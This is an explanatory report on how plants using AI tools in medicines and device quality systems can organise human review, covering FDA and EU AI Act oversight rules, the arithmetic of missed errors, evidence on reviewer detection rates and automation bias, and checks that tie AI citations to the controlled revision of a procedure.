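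A US manufacturer using such a tool inside its quality system would have to validate it, and the risk class would depend on how the company organised the review. Suppose the tool assesses 200 requirements and labels 170 "Satisfied" and 30 "Not satisfied". If an expert checks all 200 against the source, the company can argue from the FDA's materials example that the risk is not high and that lighter testing is enough. If the expert opens only the 30 apparent problems, which is tempting because it saves most of the work, a safety requirement wrongly marked "Satisfied" would pass with no human review, and the company could no longer make that argument.

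Validation is harder still if the same request produces different answers. Suzuki built 70 prompts from public FDA documents and sent each one to 14 commercial deployments, each a particular model reached through a particular service, five times on each of two days. Twelve of the 14 changed the label on at least one prompt, and the least stable changed 18 of the 70 labels within a day. On a prompt about the number of meters and measurements in a study, one run answered "Satisfied" and another "Not satisfied", citing different studies in the same document. The other three runs that day answered "Cannot determine".

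Two experts with identical files could therefore start from opposite proposals. The quoted evidence changed more often than the labels. One deployment changed its label on 11 prompts and its cited passages on 23. An auditor who reruns a request may not see what the expert saw, so the company would need to keep the exact output the expert reviewed, along with the expert's decision.

One model gave the same labels all day through both of its services, then changed one or two the next day, although its identifier had not changed. A company that did only an afternoon of exploratory testing would have concluded that the labels were stable. The same model could also behave differently through different services, so a company that records only the model's name has not recorded what it validated.

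Suzuki's pipeline returned identical output on every rerun when the hardware and settings stayed fixed, but switching to a different model of graphics processor changed 34 of 776 labels. Suzuki works for the company that built the pipeline, and nobody outside it had reproduced the result. The study measured repeatability but not accuracy, so a tool that made the same mistake every time would have scored perfectly. Repeatability still helps with change control, because a company can see which assessments an update changed and send them back to an expert.

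### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has the most detailed legal text on human oversight, but its oversight requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. They can be software features or steps that the provider specifies for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

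Under Article 14, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names, particularly where the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months.

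A provider might meet the awareness requirement with just a warning in the manual and a training module. Article 14 sets no detection rate and does not require anyone to open a source. The lopsided screen in the pressure-drop example is also compatible with the power to override, because an overseer could reverse the output, though that would take more time. Still, a provider that knew its screen discouraged corrections would have trouble defending it as effective oversight.

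Article 6 gives two routes into the high-risk category. One covers AI that is a product under listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The list includes medical device law, so diagnostic software would normally qualify if it needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices. A tool that drafts the manufacturer's procedures does not qualify by this route because it is not a component of the device. EU medicines law is not on the list, so a deviation classifier in a medicines plant does not qualify by this route either, even though its mistakes could affect patients.

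The other route is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III, such as law enforcement, credit scoring and employment. Most document assistants fall outside it too, because searching procedures, extracting batch data and proposing a deviation class are not listed uses. The entry most relevant to quality managers is employment, which covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to allocate tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits. An AI tool that scored each reviewer's diligence, or analysed deviations to rank operators by their mistakes, could be high-risk even though the tool whose output the reviewers check is not. Simple logs and counts that involve no AI would not be high-risk.

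Even for a listed use, Article 6 exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people do not qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning.

The AI Act's high-risk duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company can still borrow from Article 14 when it designs a review for a tool the article doesn't cover, but it should not tell its staff that the AI Act requires the review.

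### Aviation and banking

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI trustworthiness, in November 2025. It builds on a 2024 concept paper that sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. The lowest level includes tools that suggest decisions for a pilot or air traffic controller to make, and the deviation classifier would also be in this level. Higher levels cover systems that share tasks with people or act more independently.

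Under the concept paper, the company seeking approval has to show that the system works within its operational design domain, the documented conditions it was designed for. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within those conditions, and its user should receive explanations suited to the task and the time available. A quality system could do the same. If a classifier was tested only on deviations from sterile filling, a report from the packaging hall should reach the reviewer with a warning that the tool has not been tested on such reports. The concept paper also calls for recording enough data to explain afterwards how the system behaved and how it interacted with the user. Such a record would be more useful than a name and a time because it would include what was on the reviewer's screen.

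US bank supervisors approach the problem through model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on it, known as SR 11-7. People sufficiently independent of a model's developers and users were to validate it by checking whether its design was sound, whether it still worked as conditions changed, and whether its predictions matched actual outcomes. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with the standing to get a model changed. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models and documentation detailed enough for an outsider to follow.

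SR 11-7 also dealt with overrides, cases where staff ignored or changed a model's output. Banks were to track these and analyse whether the staff's judgement had done better than the model's. A quality unit could do the same by recording every proposal a reviewer changed and later establishing whether the reviewer or the model was right. If a reviewer accepts everything, however, there are no overrides to analyse, and the model will look excellent even if it makes errors.

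The US agencies replaced the 2011 text with revised guidance in April 2026. The revision appears to exclude generative AI, so a bank using a language model to check documents would have to apply its principles by analogy, much as a device maker does with the AI Act.

### The rules compared

For medicines, the corresponding rules are 21 CFR Part 211 in the United States and, in the EU, the GMP guide with its Chapter 4, Annex 11 and draft Annex 22.

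| Rule | Status | Who reviews | Against what | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device regulation (QMSR) with ISO 13485 | Binding since 2 February 2026 | Authorised staff, for controlled documents | Adequacy for use and the applicable requirements | Approved documents with revision status; quality records |
| FDA software assurance guidance | Non-binding, February 2026 | The manufacturer, for the software; a qualified person where the company relies on one | The software's intended use and risk | Risk analysis, test results, conclusion, tester and date |
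| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law; high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Competent, trained overseers chosen by the deployer | The system's known capacities and limits | System logs, generally for at least six months |
| EASA proposals on AI trustworthiness | 2024 concept paper and 2025 proposal | The company seeking approval; the pilot, controller or other user in operation | The documented operating conditions | Data that can explain the system's behaviour and its interaction with the user |
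| US guidance on model risk in banking | Non-binding; 2011 text, described here, replaced in 2026 | Validators independent of the model's developers and users | Sound design, current performance and actual outcomes | Model inventory, documentation, validation results, override analysis |

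## Deciding how much output people check, and who checks it

To put "a qualified person reviews the output" into practice, the plant in the running example has to name a reviewer and decide how many hours to allot. Neither the FDA's "any output" nor clauses 3.3 and 10.5 of the EU's draft Annex 22 give a number of hours, so the plant has to set its own. It should start with what it uses the tool for, because some uses need more checking than others.

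### Ranking the uses

For each use, the plant estimates how much harm a wrong output could do and how likely somebody is to notice the mistake later. Quality staff will recognise this from failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method that scores possible failures on severity, frequency and ease of detection.

How closely people check an output should depend partly on how likely an error is to be caught later, which is easy to overlook. If a draft procedure contains a wrong limit, an approver, a trainer or operators who know the equipment may still catch it. A wrong "critical" classification comes to light within days because it sets off a full investigation. But a wrong "minor" classification closes the file, and nobody then has a reason to look again. The same tool therefore needs closer review when it proposes "minor" than when it proposes "critical".

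People defer to a machine more when its output is hard to corroborate, according to the medical education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. So reviewers are most at risk of signing too quickly when they have to check an output against four different systems.

For the example plant, the ranking might look like this:

| Use of the tool | Harm if wrong | Would anyone notice later? | Review |
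|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a deviation class | High, since a wrong "minor" can end an investigation early | Seldom for "minor", usually for "critical" | Every proposal, with the procedure and the original records open |
| Drafting a procedure | High, since the error recurs in every batch | Often, because several people read it before and during use | Every draft, line by line |
| Extracting data from batch records | Varies by field | Sometimes, if another system holds the same figure | Every record, with the closest comparison for fields that affect release |
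| Answering an operator's question | High if the operator acts on it | Almost never | Impossible before use, so the plant limits what the tool may answer |
| Summarising planning meetings | Low | Often | A sample |

Answers to operators' questions are hard to check in time. The plant can read a sample of the logged answers each week to learn which kinds of question the tool gets wrong, but by then the operators have already acted on the answers, for example by rinsing a vessel.

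### The arithmetic of missed errors

A plant can review every output, a random sample, or only the outputs that something has flagged as doubtful. For the first two, a short formula gives the number of errors that get through:

Missed errors = N × p × (1 − s × d)

If a system produces N outputs with error rate p, N × p of them are wrong. If people review a random share s of the outputs and detect a share d of the errors they review, they catch a fraction s × d of the wrong outputs, and the rest go into the record.

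The example plant has 400 AI outputs a month, and 5% of them (20) are wrong. If people review all the outputs and catch 70% of the errors, 6 errors get through. If they review half, 13 get through. The table below adds cases with better models and worse reviewers.

| Error rate (wrong outputs a month) | No review | Half reviewed, 70% caught | All reviewed, 70% caught | All reviewed, 30% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
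| 5% (20) | 20 | 13 | 6 | 14 |
| 2.5% (10) | 10 | 6.5 | 3 | 7 |
| 1% (4) | 4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

If the detection rate d stays constant, halving the model's error rate halves the missed errors, however much of the output the plant reviews. The gain from better reviewing depends on how much reviewers see. If the output contains 20 errors and reviewers see all of it, raising detection from 70% to 85% cuts the missed errors from 6 to 3, the same result as halving the model's error rate. If they see half, the same improvement cuts missed errors only from 13 to 11.5, and even perfect reviewers would miss the 10 errors in the half they don't see.

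The share of errors caught depends only on the product of s, the share of outputs reviewed, and d, the detection rate, so reviewing half the outputs at a detection rate of 70% catches as many errors as reviewing all of them at 35%. A plant that spreads its reviewers across every output could therefore catch fewer errors than one that has them check half the outputs carefully.

The formula leaves out one benefit of sampling, that errors found in a sample can trigger more review. If reviewers find seven errors in 200 proposals, the plant can check the other 200 before anyone relies on them. This works only if the sample is random, because staff who pick their own cases tend to pick odd-looking ones, and a proposal wrongly rated "minor" usually looks ordinary.

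For US medicines plants, however, the FDA's phrase "any output" leaves little room to skip proposals that staff will act on under GMP. Plants can still use sampling to decide how thoroughly to check each proposal. Suppose a plant gives a random half of its proposals the full check, which detects 70% of errors, and has someone read the other half against the displayed extract, which detects perhaps 30%. If each half contains 10 errors, 3 get through from the first and 7 from the second. That total of 10 is four more than with full checks throughout, for rather less work. This would be hard to defend for the uses at the top of the ranking, where the pressure drop may be one of the four extra errors missed.

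### Reviewing only what a flag picks out

A flag can come from the tool's own confidence score, a fixed rule or a second model. When people review only flagged proposals, the share of errors that reaches them depends on how good the flag is. If flags mark 80% of the wrong proposals and 80% of flags are correct, the plant reviews 20 proposals a month, of which 16 are wrong. At 70% detection, it catches about 11 errors and lets about 9 through. Random review of 200 proposals lets 13 through, so flagging appears to miss fewer errors with a tenth as many reviews.

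Those two 80% figures are the starting assumptions in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of case review in the US food-benefit programme. When the simulated flags caught only 60% of the errors they could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did when ordinary review of unflagged cases also continued. When the flags caught every detectable error, the counts were 21 and 27, so continuing ordinary review brought more jurisdictions to the target than perfecting the flags did.

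The combined approach also had a weakness. Flagged cases got no ordinary review afterwards, so nobody checked whether the reviewer had handled the flag well. A plant that copies the approach could send some of its resolved flags for a second review.

Flags are also likely to miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested language models that scored clinical notes against the consultation transcripts they were drafted from. Each model scored pairs of notes that differed by one error. When the error was an added or altered statement, eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the other 79% to 94% of the time. When the error was a missing fact, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is what chance would produce.

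The model caught more omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better version of this procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, but also 6.2% of clean ones. If all 20 of the plant's errors were omissions and its flags did equally well, reviewers would see about seven of them and catch five, leaving 15 undetected. This figure is only illustrative because it applies a result from clinical notes to deviation reports, but a plant that reviews only flagged cases should know which kinds of error its flags miss.

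People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues point to a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught few errors overall, but caught omissions about as often as false statements. This is a reason to have people check a random sample of unflagged outputs, and mild evidence against the idea that omissions are the hardest errors for human reviewers to catch.

### What detection rate to assume

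The 70% detection rate in the example was an assumption, and most of the evidence on unaided reviewers suggests a lower rate. In the Biro study, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with it adequately, a detection rate of 25% to 35%, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

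*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard risk categories after seeing a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped a good deal, but very experienced readers still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, either because they followed it or because they made a mistake of their own.

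In the largest set of experiments, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers, for 9,593 trials in all. Most participants could consult a chatbot that the experimenters had set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and used it on about half of their trials. On those trials, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Across all the experiments, participants adopted 73.2% of the wrong answers they received.

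The chatbot made people do worse when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot solved 31.5% of the puzzles it was set to get wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without it. Those with the chatbot were also about 12 points more confident overall on a 100-point scale, even though half of its answers were wrong.

Payment and feedback together helped people catch wrong answers. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, against 20.0% in the control group, and also accepted slightly more of the correct ones, so they had become better at telling right from wrong, not just more suspicious. Quality reviewers rarely learn whether a past classification was correct, although a plant could arrange for that.

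By contrast, *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were very common in those notes, and garbled words are often easy to spot, whereas an incorrect "minor" classification reads as smoothly as a correct one.

None of the participants were quality reviewers. Quality staff work from a written procedure, have the source documents and sign their names, all of which might raise the detection rate. Their rate might also be lower, because errors in the experiments were far more frequent than one in twenty and the participants had not already reviewed many deviations that day. Shaw told PsyPost that the puzzle experiments were a clean demonstration "rather than a complete map of AI use in the wild". Until a plant has measured its own detection rate, 30% is a safer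 planning figure than 70%. At 30%, reviewers who check every output miss 14 errors a month.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

The formula also holds the detection rate fixed as the error rate changes, but research on searching for rare things suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect or low-prevalence effect, and have found it in baggage screening and radiology.

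In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in each block of images. When the proportion was 10%, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As the proportion rose, they missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms. They were more inclined to answer "normal" when cancer was rare, so the misses were a systematic bias and would not average out as random errors would.

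A reviewer who has seen 19 sound proposals in a row might similarly settle doubtful cases in the tool's favour. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens when people review AI-written text, and reading a procedure differs from glancing at a cell. The nearest evidence is *Counting the Bandages* (2026), in which an AI reviewer checked AI-drafted financial briefs and could look up lines of the company accounts. When truthfully told the error rate, the reviewer made more checks as the rate rose. It's plausible that people also adjust their effort to the number of errors they expect, but the experiment did not include any people.

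If the effect does carry over, small improvements in a model might not reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers. Suppose a new version halves the plant's error rate to 2.5%, leaving 10 wrong proposals a month. If the reviewers relax and their detection rate falls from 70% to 40%, they miss 6 errors a month, the same as before.

A large improvement in the model still reduces the errors that get through, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, the errors that get through amount to 1.5% of all outputs. Once the model's error rate is below 1.5%, the plant has fewer errors in its records than before, even if reviewers stop checking. But each error caught takes more review time. At 15 minutes each, 400 checks a month take 100 hours. If 20 outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 70%, they find 14 errors, at about seven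 hours per error. If 4 are wrong and they catch 30%, they find about one, at more than 80 hours. A manager will find those hours hard to justify, although that one error might be serious.

Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy. On a platform where people label medical images, they kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20% but changed the share among the test images on which workers received feedback. When half of the test images showed cancerous cells, workers missed fewer in the real work. A plant could similarly give reviewers practice sets with many wrong proposals, which would also help it measure its own detection rate. Reviewers would probably make more false rejections, which take time but are less dangerous than accepting a wrong "minor".

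### When the volume grows

Reviewing 20 proposals a day at 15 minutes each takes one reviewer five hours. If the plant extends the tool to complaints and the number of proposals doubles, the same reviewer would need ten hours a day, which is not sustainable. Software companies have already faced this problem.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the software, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. Output per developer doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 because more people were also submitting work. The pool of reviewers grew only by a factor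 of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median size of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. As human review declined, automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

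A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since good work may need no comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues caution that these quality measures miss many defects and that the company may have labelled the safer changes as AI-written. The study also covered only one firm, which had unlimited AI budgets.

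*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active accounts may have produced most of it.

Even if software teams reduced review without harm, that would be weak evidence that a medicines plant could do the same. Faulty code often crashes, and a developer can reverse it in minutes. When a plant wrongly classes a deviation as minor, there is no crash to reveal the mistake, and the plant can't recall the batch that quickly. The ranking was based on this same difference in how readily errors are found later.

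He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity as seriously as output, set targets for how much people review and how deeply, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. For the plant, this means working out how many proposals its reviewers can check properly in a day and limiting the tool to that number. Otherwise the reviewers will choose for themselves what to skim, probably on the busiest days.

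In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%), but when they resisted a wrong answer, they found the right one less often. A hurried reviewer who senses that a "minor" classification is wrong may still not work out the right one.

### Adding a second reviewer

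If two reviewers work independently and each catches 70% of errors, both will miss 9%, or about 2 of the plant's 20 errors a month. One reviewer alone would miss 6, so the second catches about four more. The second also catches about four more if each reviewer catches only 30%, which reduces the number missed from 14 to about 10. The gain is largest, at five errors a month, when each reviewer catches half. A second review takes another 100 hours, and if each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the correct proposals, false rejections rise from 19 to about 37.

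The calculation depends on the reviewers being independent, which is difficult to achieve. For some high-risk medicines, hospitals use independent double checks, in which a second nurse works out the dose without seeing the first nurse's answer. Research on whether this prevents errors has had mixed results, and in practice the second nurse often knows the first one's answer. At the plant, both reviewers would see the same proposal, "minor", beside the same extract from revision 6. If the second reviewer also sees the first one's signature, they have another reason to agree. Each may also work less hard because they know the other is checking too.

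Extra reviewers may not help if they share a bias. Epping and colleagues took majority votes from groups of up to seven students. Larger groups made fewer mistakes in most conditions, but they missed more cancerous cells when only 10% of the cells were cancerous. The paper explains this with a simple case in which each person is right with probability q. A majority of three is then right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is lower than q whenever q is below one half. The students caught 48.9% of the cancerous cells in that condition, so by this formula a majority vote of three would catch 48.4%.

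If either reviewer objects to a proposal, the plant should hold it until someone has checked the procedure and the pressure trace, and should never settle the disagreement by vote. Under this rule, a second reviewer can't increase the number of missed errors unless the first becomes less careful. Second reviews are expensive, so it makes sense to use them for the proposals at the top of the ranking, such as every proposed "minor" rating for a sterile area. It also makes sense to withhold the first reviewer's decision from the second.

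### Naming the reviewer

The reviewer needs to know the process well enough to notice what is missing, and needs access to the original records and the authority to change the class without asking permission. At the example plant, this would be a named member of the quality unit who has trained on revision 7 and did not investigate the deviation. In the puzzle experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, but trust in AI is a poor basis for choosing staff.

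The procedure should also list what the signature covers. For a deviation class, the reviewer might be responsible for confirming that the class follows from the revision in force on the day of classification, that the duration and limits agree with the pressure trace, and that no other clause rules the class out. A reviewer with this list can tell when a check is unfinished, which is unclear from the word "reviewed" alone.

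Other people are responsible for the parts of the process that the reviewer does not control. The tool's owner is responsible for replacing revision 6 in its files, and whoever accepted the test results is responsible for the claim that the tool is right 95% of the time. The head of the quality unit is responsible for the number of proposals in each reviewer's queue. If the plant does not assign these responsibilities, the last person who signed is held responsible for every failure, including those they had no way of seeing. Attorneys in National Law Review point out that the manufacturer and the people acting for it remain legally liable whatever the software did.

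The reviewer must also be able to decline to review a proposal. If 40 proposals arrive on a day when there is time to review only 20, the procedure should allow the other 20 to wait, or let staff classify those deviations directly from the procedure, as they did before the plant had the tool.

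## Linking each AI statement to the controlled document

Reviewers spend much of their 15 minutes per proposal finding the right clause in the right revision. The tool can do part of that work in advance by attaching a citation to each statement. If the citation gives only a document number, the reviewer still has to search the document. When it also gives the revision, clause and exact words, software can check some of it before a person sees it, and the person can check the rest quickly.

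Most tools that cite documents use retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the documents into passages, searches for those closest to the question, and instructs a language model to answer from them. The model can still misread the passages, and the search can return the wrong ones.

### Searching only what is in force

The plant first decides which documents the search can reach. When the software loads a procedure, it should split the text by clause and store the document number, revision, clause number and effective date with each passage, adding the withdrawal date once there is one. Each search must exclude passages that were not in force on the relevant date before it ranks the rest by similarity, because clause 6.3 in revision 6 and clause 6.3 in revision 7 differ by one word and would rank almost equally.

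A simple "current" label on each file isn't enough, because the pressure limit and the classification rule follow different dates.

*RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant for pharmaceutical regulation built with Roche. The assistant loads compliance documents from a shared Google drive and detects new, changed and deleted files by tracking each file's timestamp and checksum, a short code that changes when the content does. The paper describes no filter by revision or effective date. If both revisions of the plant's procedure were on such a drive, both would be searchable, and an approved revision would become searchable as soon as someone uploaded it, perhaps weeks before it took effect.

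RegGuard adds a better way of finding passages. It joins distant parts of a document when their meaning is similar, such as a definition in the main text and a clarification in an appendix, and a second model trained on regulatory questions re-ranks the results. The test used 967 questions on 139 documents, and GPT-4 wrote both the questions and the reference answers. With 15 passages retrieved per question, an automated check found support in them for 92.5% of the factual statements in the system's answers, against 85.2% with ordinary document splitting and no re-ranking. The passages included at least one from the question's source file 80.4% of the time, against 60.3%.

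The right file was therefore missing for about a fifth of the questions, yet only 7.5% of statements lacked support, so many statements must have been supported by some other file. That file may often have contained the same rule, but on a drive with old revisions it could also be an outdated one, such as revision 6.

Two compliance officers checked a random 15% of the questions and answers. They rated the supporting evidence 4.25 out of 5, but the questions only 2.89 for relevance to real compliance work. Yang and colleagues did not test whether staff using the assistant caught its mistakes.

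### Quoting the passage

The model's instructions should let it say that the passages aren't enough to answer the question. A classifier that must return "minor", "major" or "critical" will return one of them even if the search found nothing useful. The device-document tool described by Suzuki allows "Cannot determine", and the model chose that label for 324 of 776 assessments in the main test run.

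Each statement also needs its own citation, since one reference at the end of a paragraph leaves the reviewer to guess which statements it covers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a public evaluation of RAG systems in which participants had to break answers into sentences and link each one to supporting passages.

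The citation should include a verbatim quotation, because rewording loses information. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems that pass text between several AI agents. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the copied extracts were faulty, compared with 62.0% of sentences that combined all the documents a search had returned. The comparison favours the extracts, because their only possible fault was missing context. In another system, only 0.9% of single-document summaries were faulty, so merging sources seems to do more damage than rewording.

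Software can then look for the quotation in the stored passage without using any AI. The check in Suzuki's pipeline ignores differences in spacing and quotation marks, and where the model has shortened a quotation with an ellipsis, each part must appear in the passage. The software deletes any quotation that fails, and if none is left it changes the label to "Cannot determine". In the main run it deleted 41 quotations and changed 32 labels. A label stays if at least one of its quotations passes, even when a deleted one was its main support, so a plant might prefer to flag every failure. Without this check, the share of quotations that were in the source ranged from 88% to 99.5% across the 14 commercial deployments.

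A test that requires quotations to match the source exactly can be too strict. *GRACE* (2026), which built a set of questions on Canadian statutes, found that its model often joined the opening words of a provision to one subparagraph and skipped the text between. A plain text search would reject that quotation although both parts are real. The project therefore sorted quotations into five tiers (identical, identical after tidying, assembled from genuine fragments, partial, and unsupported) and discarded questions that relied on the last two. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), a project on plants and animals, 90.12% of 5.4 million quotations matched their source exactly, and many of the failures came from how the software had stored the text. For a controlled document, quotations assembled from fragments still deserve a flag, since the skipped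 words may contain an exception such as "except when vials stand open".

A loose test is worse because it can accept a quotation with the wrong limit. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a tool for judging whether research papers are new, accepts a quotation if its confidence score is above 0.6. The underlying similarity ratio is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in both texts. If "five" is changed to "ten" in the sentence "A pressure loss of up to five minutes may be classed as minor", 12 of the 13 words still match, so the ratio is 24/26, or 0.92. A plant that applied the 0.6 threshold to this ratio would accept the altered sentence.

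### Testing whether the passage supports the statement

A quotation may appear in the controlled document and still not support the statement beside it. A person can judge whether it does, and a second model can approximate that judgement. *VeriCite* (2025) uses a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and discards statements that don't follow from their cited passages. That makes sense for a search engine, but in a deviation report it could remove a warning about open vials because the warning was badly cited. The plant should instead keep the statement and mark it as poorly cited.

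*InsightRAG* (2026), a system for writing scientific surveys, uses a language model to label whether a passage supports every material assertion in a claim, supports only part of the claim or a weaker version of it, or doesn't support it. The system counts the first two labels as "supported". A quality unit should treat partial support as a failure until someone has reviewed it, because a passage that reads "may be classed as minor" only partly supports the claim "is minor".

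These checkers make many mistakes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results and compared an automated checker with human coders on 100 statements. They agreed on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the checker rejected a statement that the coders considered supported, and in the other three it passed one that they considered unsupported. Hirsch and colleagues' method matched the final human label on 76% of 50 sentences, though it had six labels to choose from and the human annotators did not always agree with each other at first. If the plant's checker raised false alarms at the rate in Agnoli's sample, it would wrongly flag about 64 of the 400 monthly proposals. That is tolerable if a flag means only that a proposal needs a closer read, but reviewers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore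 the flags.

How the tool should handle a failed test depends on the use. If an operator asks how long to rinse a vessel, the tool should refuse to answer and direct the operator to the procedure, because nobody reviews the reply. For a deviation, it can flag the proposal or leave the class blank for the reviewer to fill in. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tax assistant that must cite a document or decline to answer. When its documents held no answer, it declined 88% of the time and answered the other 12%.

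The plant then saves the passages, the test results and the model's full output with the deviation record. The plant may be unable to run the question again later. Suzuki points out that companies must keep device documentation for at least ten years, while providers retire hosted models at a few months' notice. Each log entry in that pipeline also contains a code computed from the previous entry, so a later alteration would show.

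### How often citations fail

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, asked 14 models to research questions on the web and write cited reports, then tested the citations. Twelve of the models had working links more than 94% of the time. For the commercial models, more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the specific facts, as judged by a language model calibrated against human review. Support was as low as 24% for an open-source model. A reviewer who checks only that a link opens a relevant page can therefore miss the more common problem, which is that the page doesn't support the statement.

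More searching made this worse. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Both models have since been superseded. RegGuard's results suggest that poor selection is as much the cause as volume. When the number of passages rose from 3 to 15, the share of supported statements fell from 89.0% to 85.2% with ordinary splitting but rose from 91.1% to 92.5% with RegGuard's own methods.

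*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports higher figures from a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks. The table lists them with the others.

| System | Task | How support was judged | Citations that supported the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax assistant (2026) | 55 queries on a closed set of tax documents | Human reviewers | 94.5% |
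| Claude with search (2025) | Research tasks on the web | Benchmark's citation test | 94% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (2025) | The same research tasks | Benchmark's citation test | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | Research questions on the web | Language model as judge | 76.8% |
| Google AI Overviews (September 2026) | 3,611 health questions | Automated checker, corrected for its known errors | 56.7% |
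| GPT-5.4 (2026) | Research questions on the web | Language model as judge | 47.7% |

The figures can't be ranked because the judges and tasks differ too much. The tax assistant is closest to the plant's situation because it answers from a fixed set of documents, but its test had only 55 queries, so one answer changes the result by nearly two percentage points. If 94.5% held at the plant and each proposal had one citation, 22 of the 400 citations a month would fail to support their statement. None of the figures comes from a working quality system. Google's figure leaves out statements with no citation, and Agnoli and colleagues found that 20.8% of all statements were uncited factual claims.

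### The pressure drop, cited from two revisions

The table below shows a possible citation record for the isolator deviation, then the same record with the superseded revision. The document number, dates and wording are invented.

| Field | Record citing revision 7 | Record citing revision 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed class | Major | Minor |
| Statement about the event | Pressure stayed below 10.0 millibar for six minutes | The same |
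| Source for the event | Isolator pressure trace, 17 September 2026, from 03:14 | The same |
| Source for the rule | QP-114, clause 6.3 | The same |
| Revision and effective date | 7, from 4 September 2026 | 6, from 11 March 2024 |
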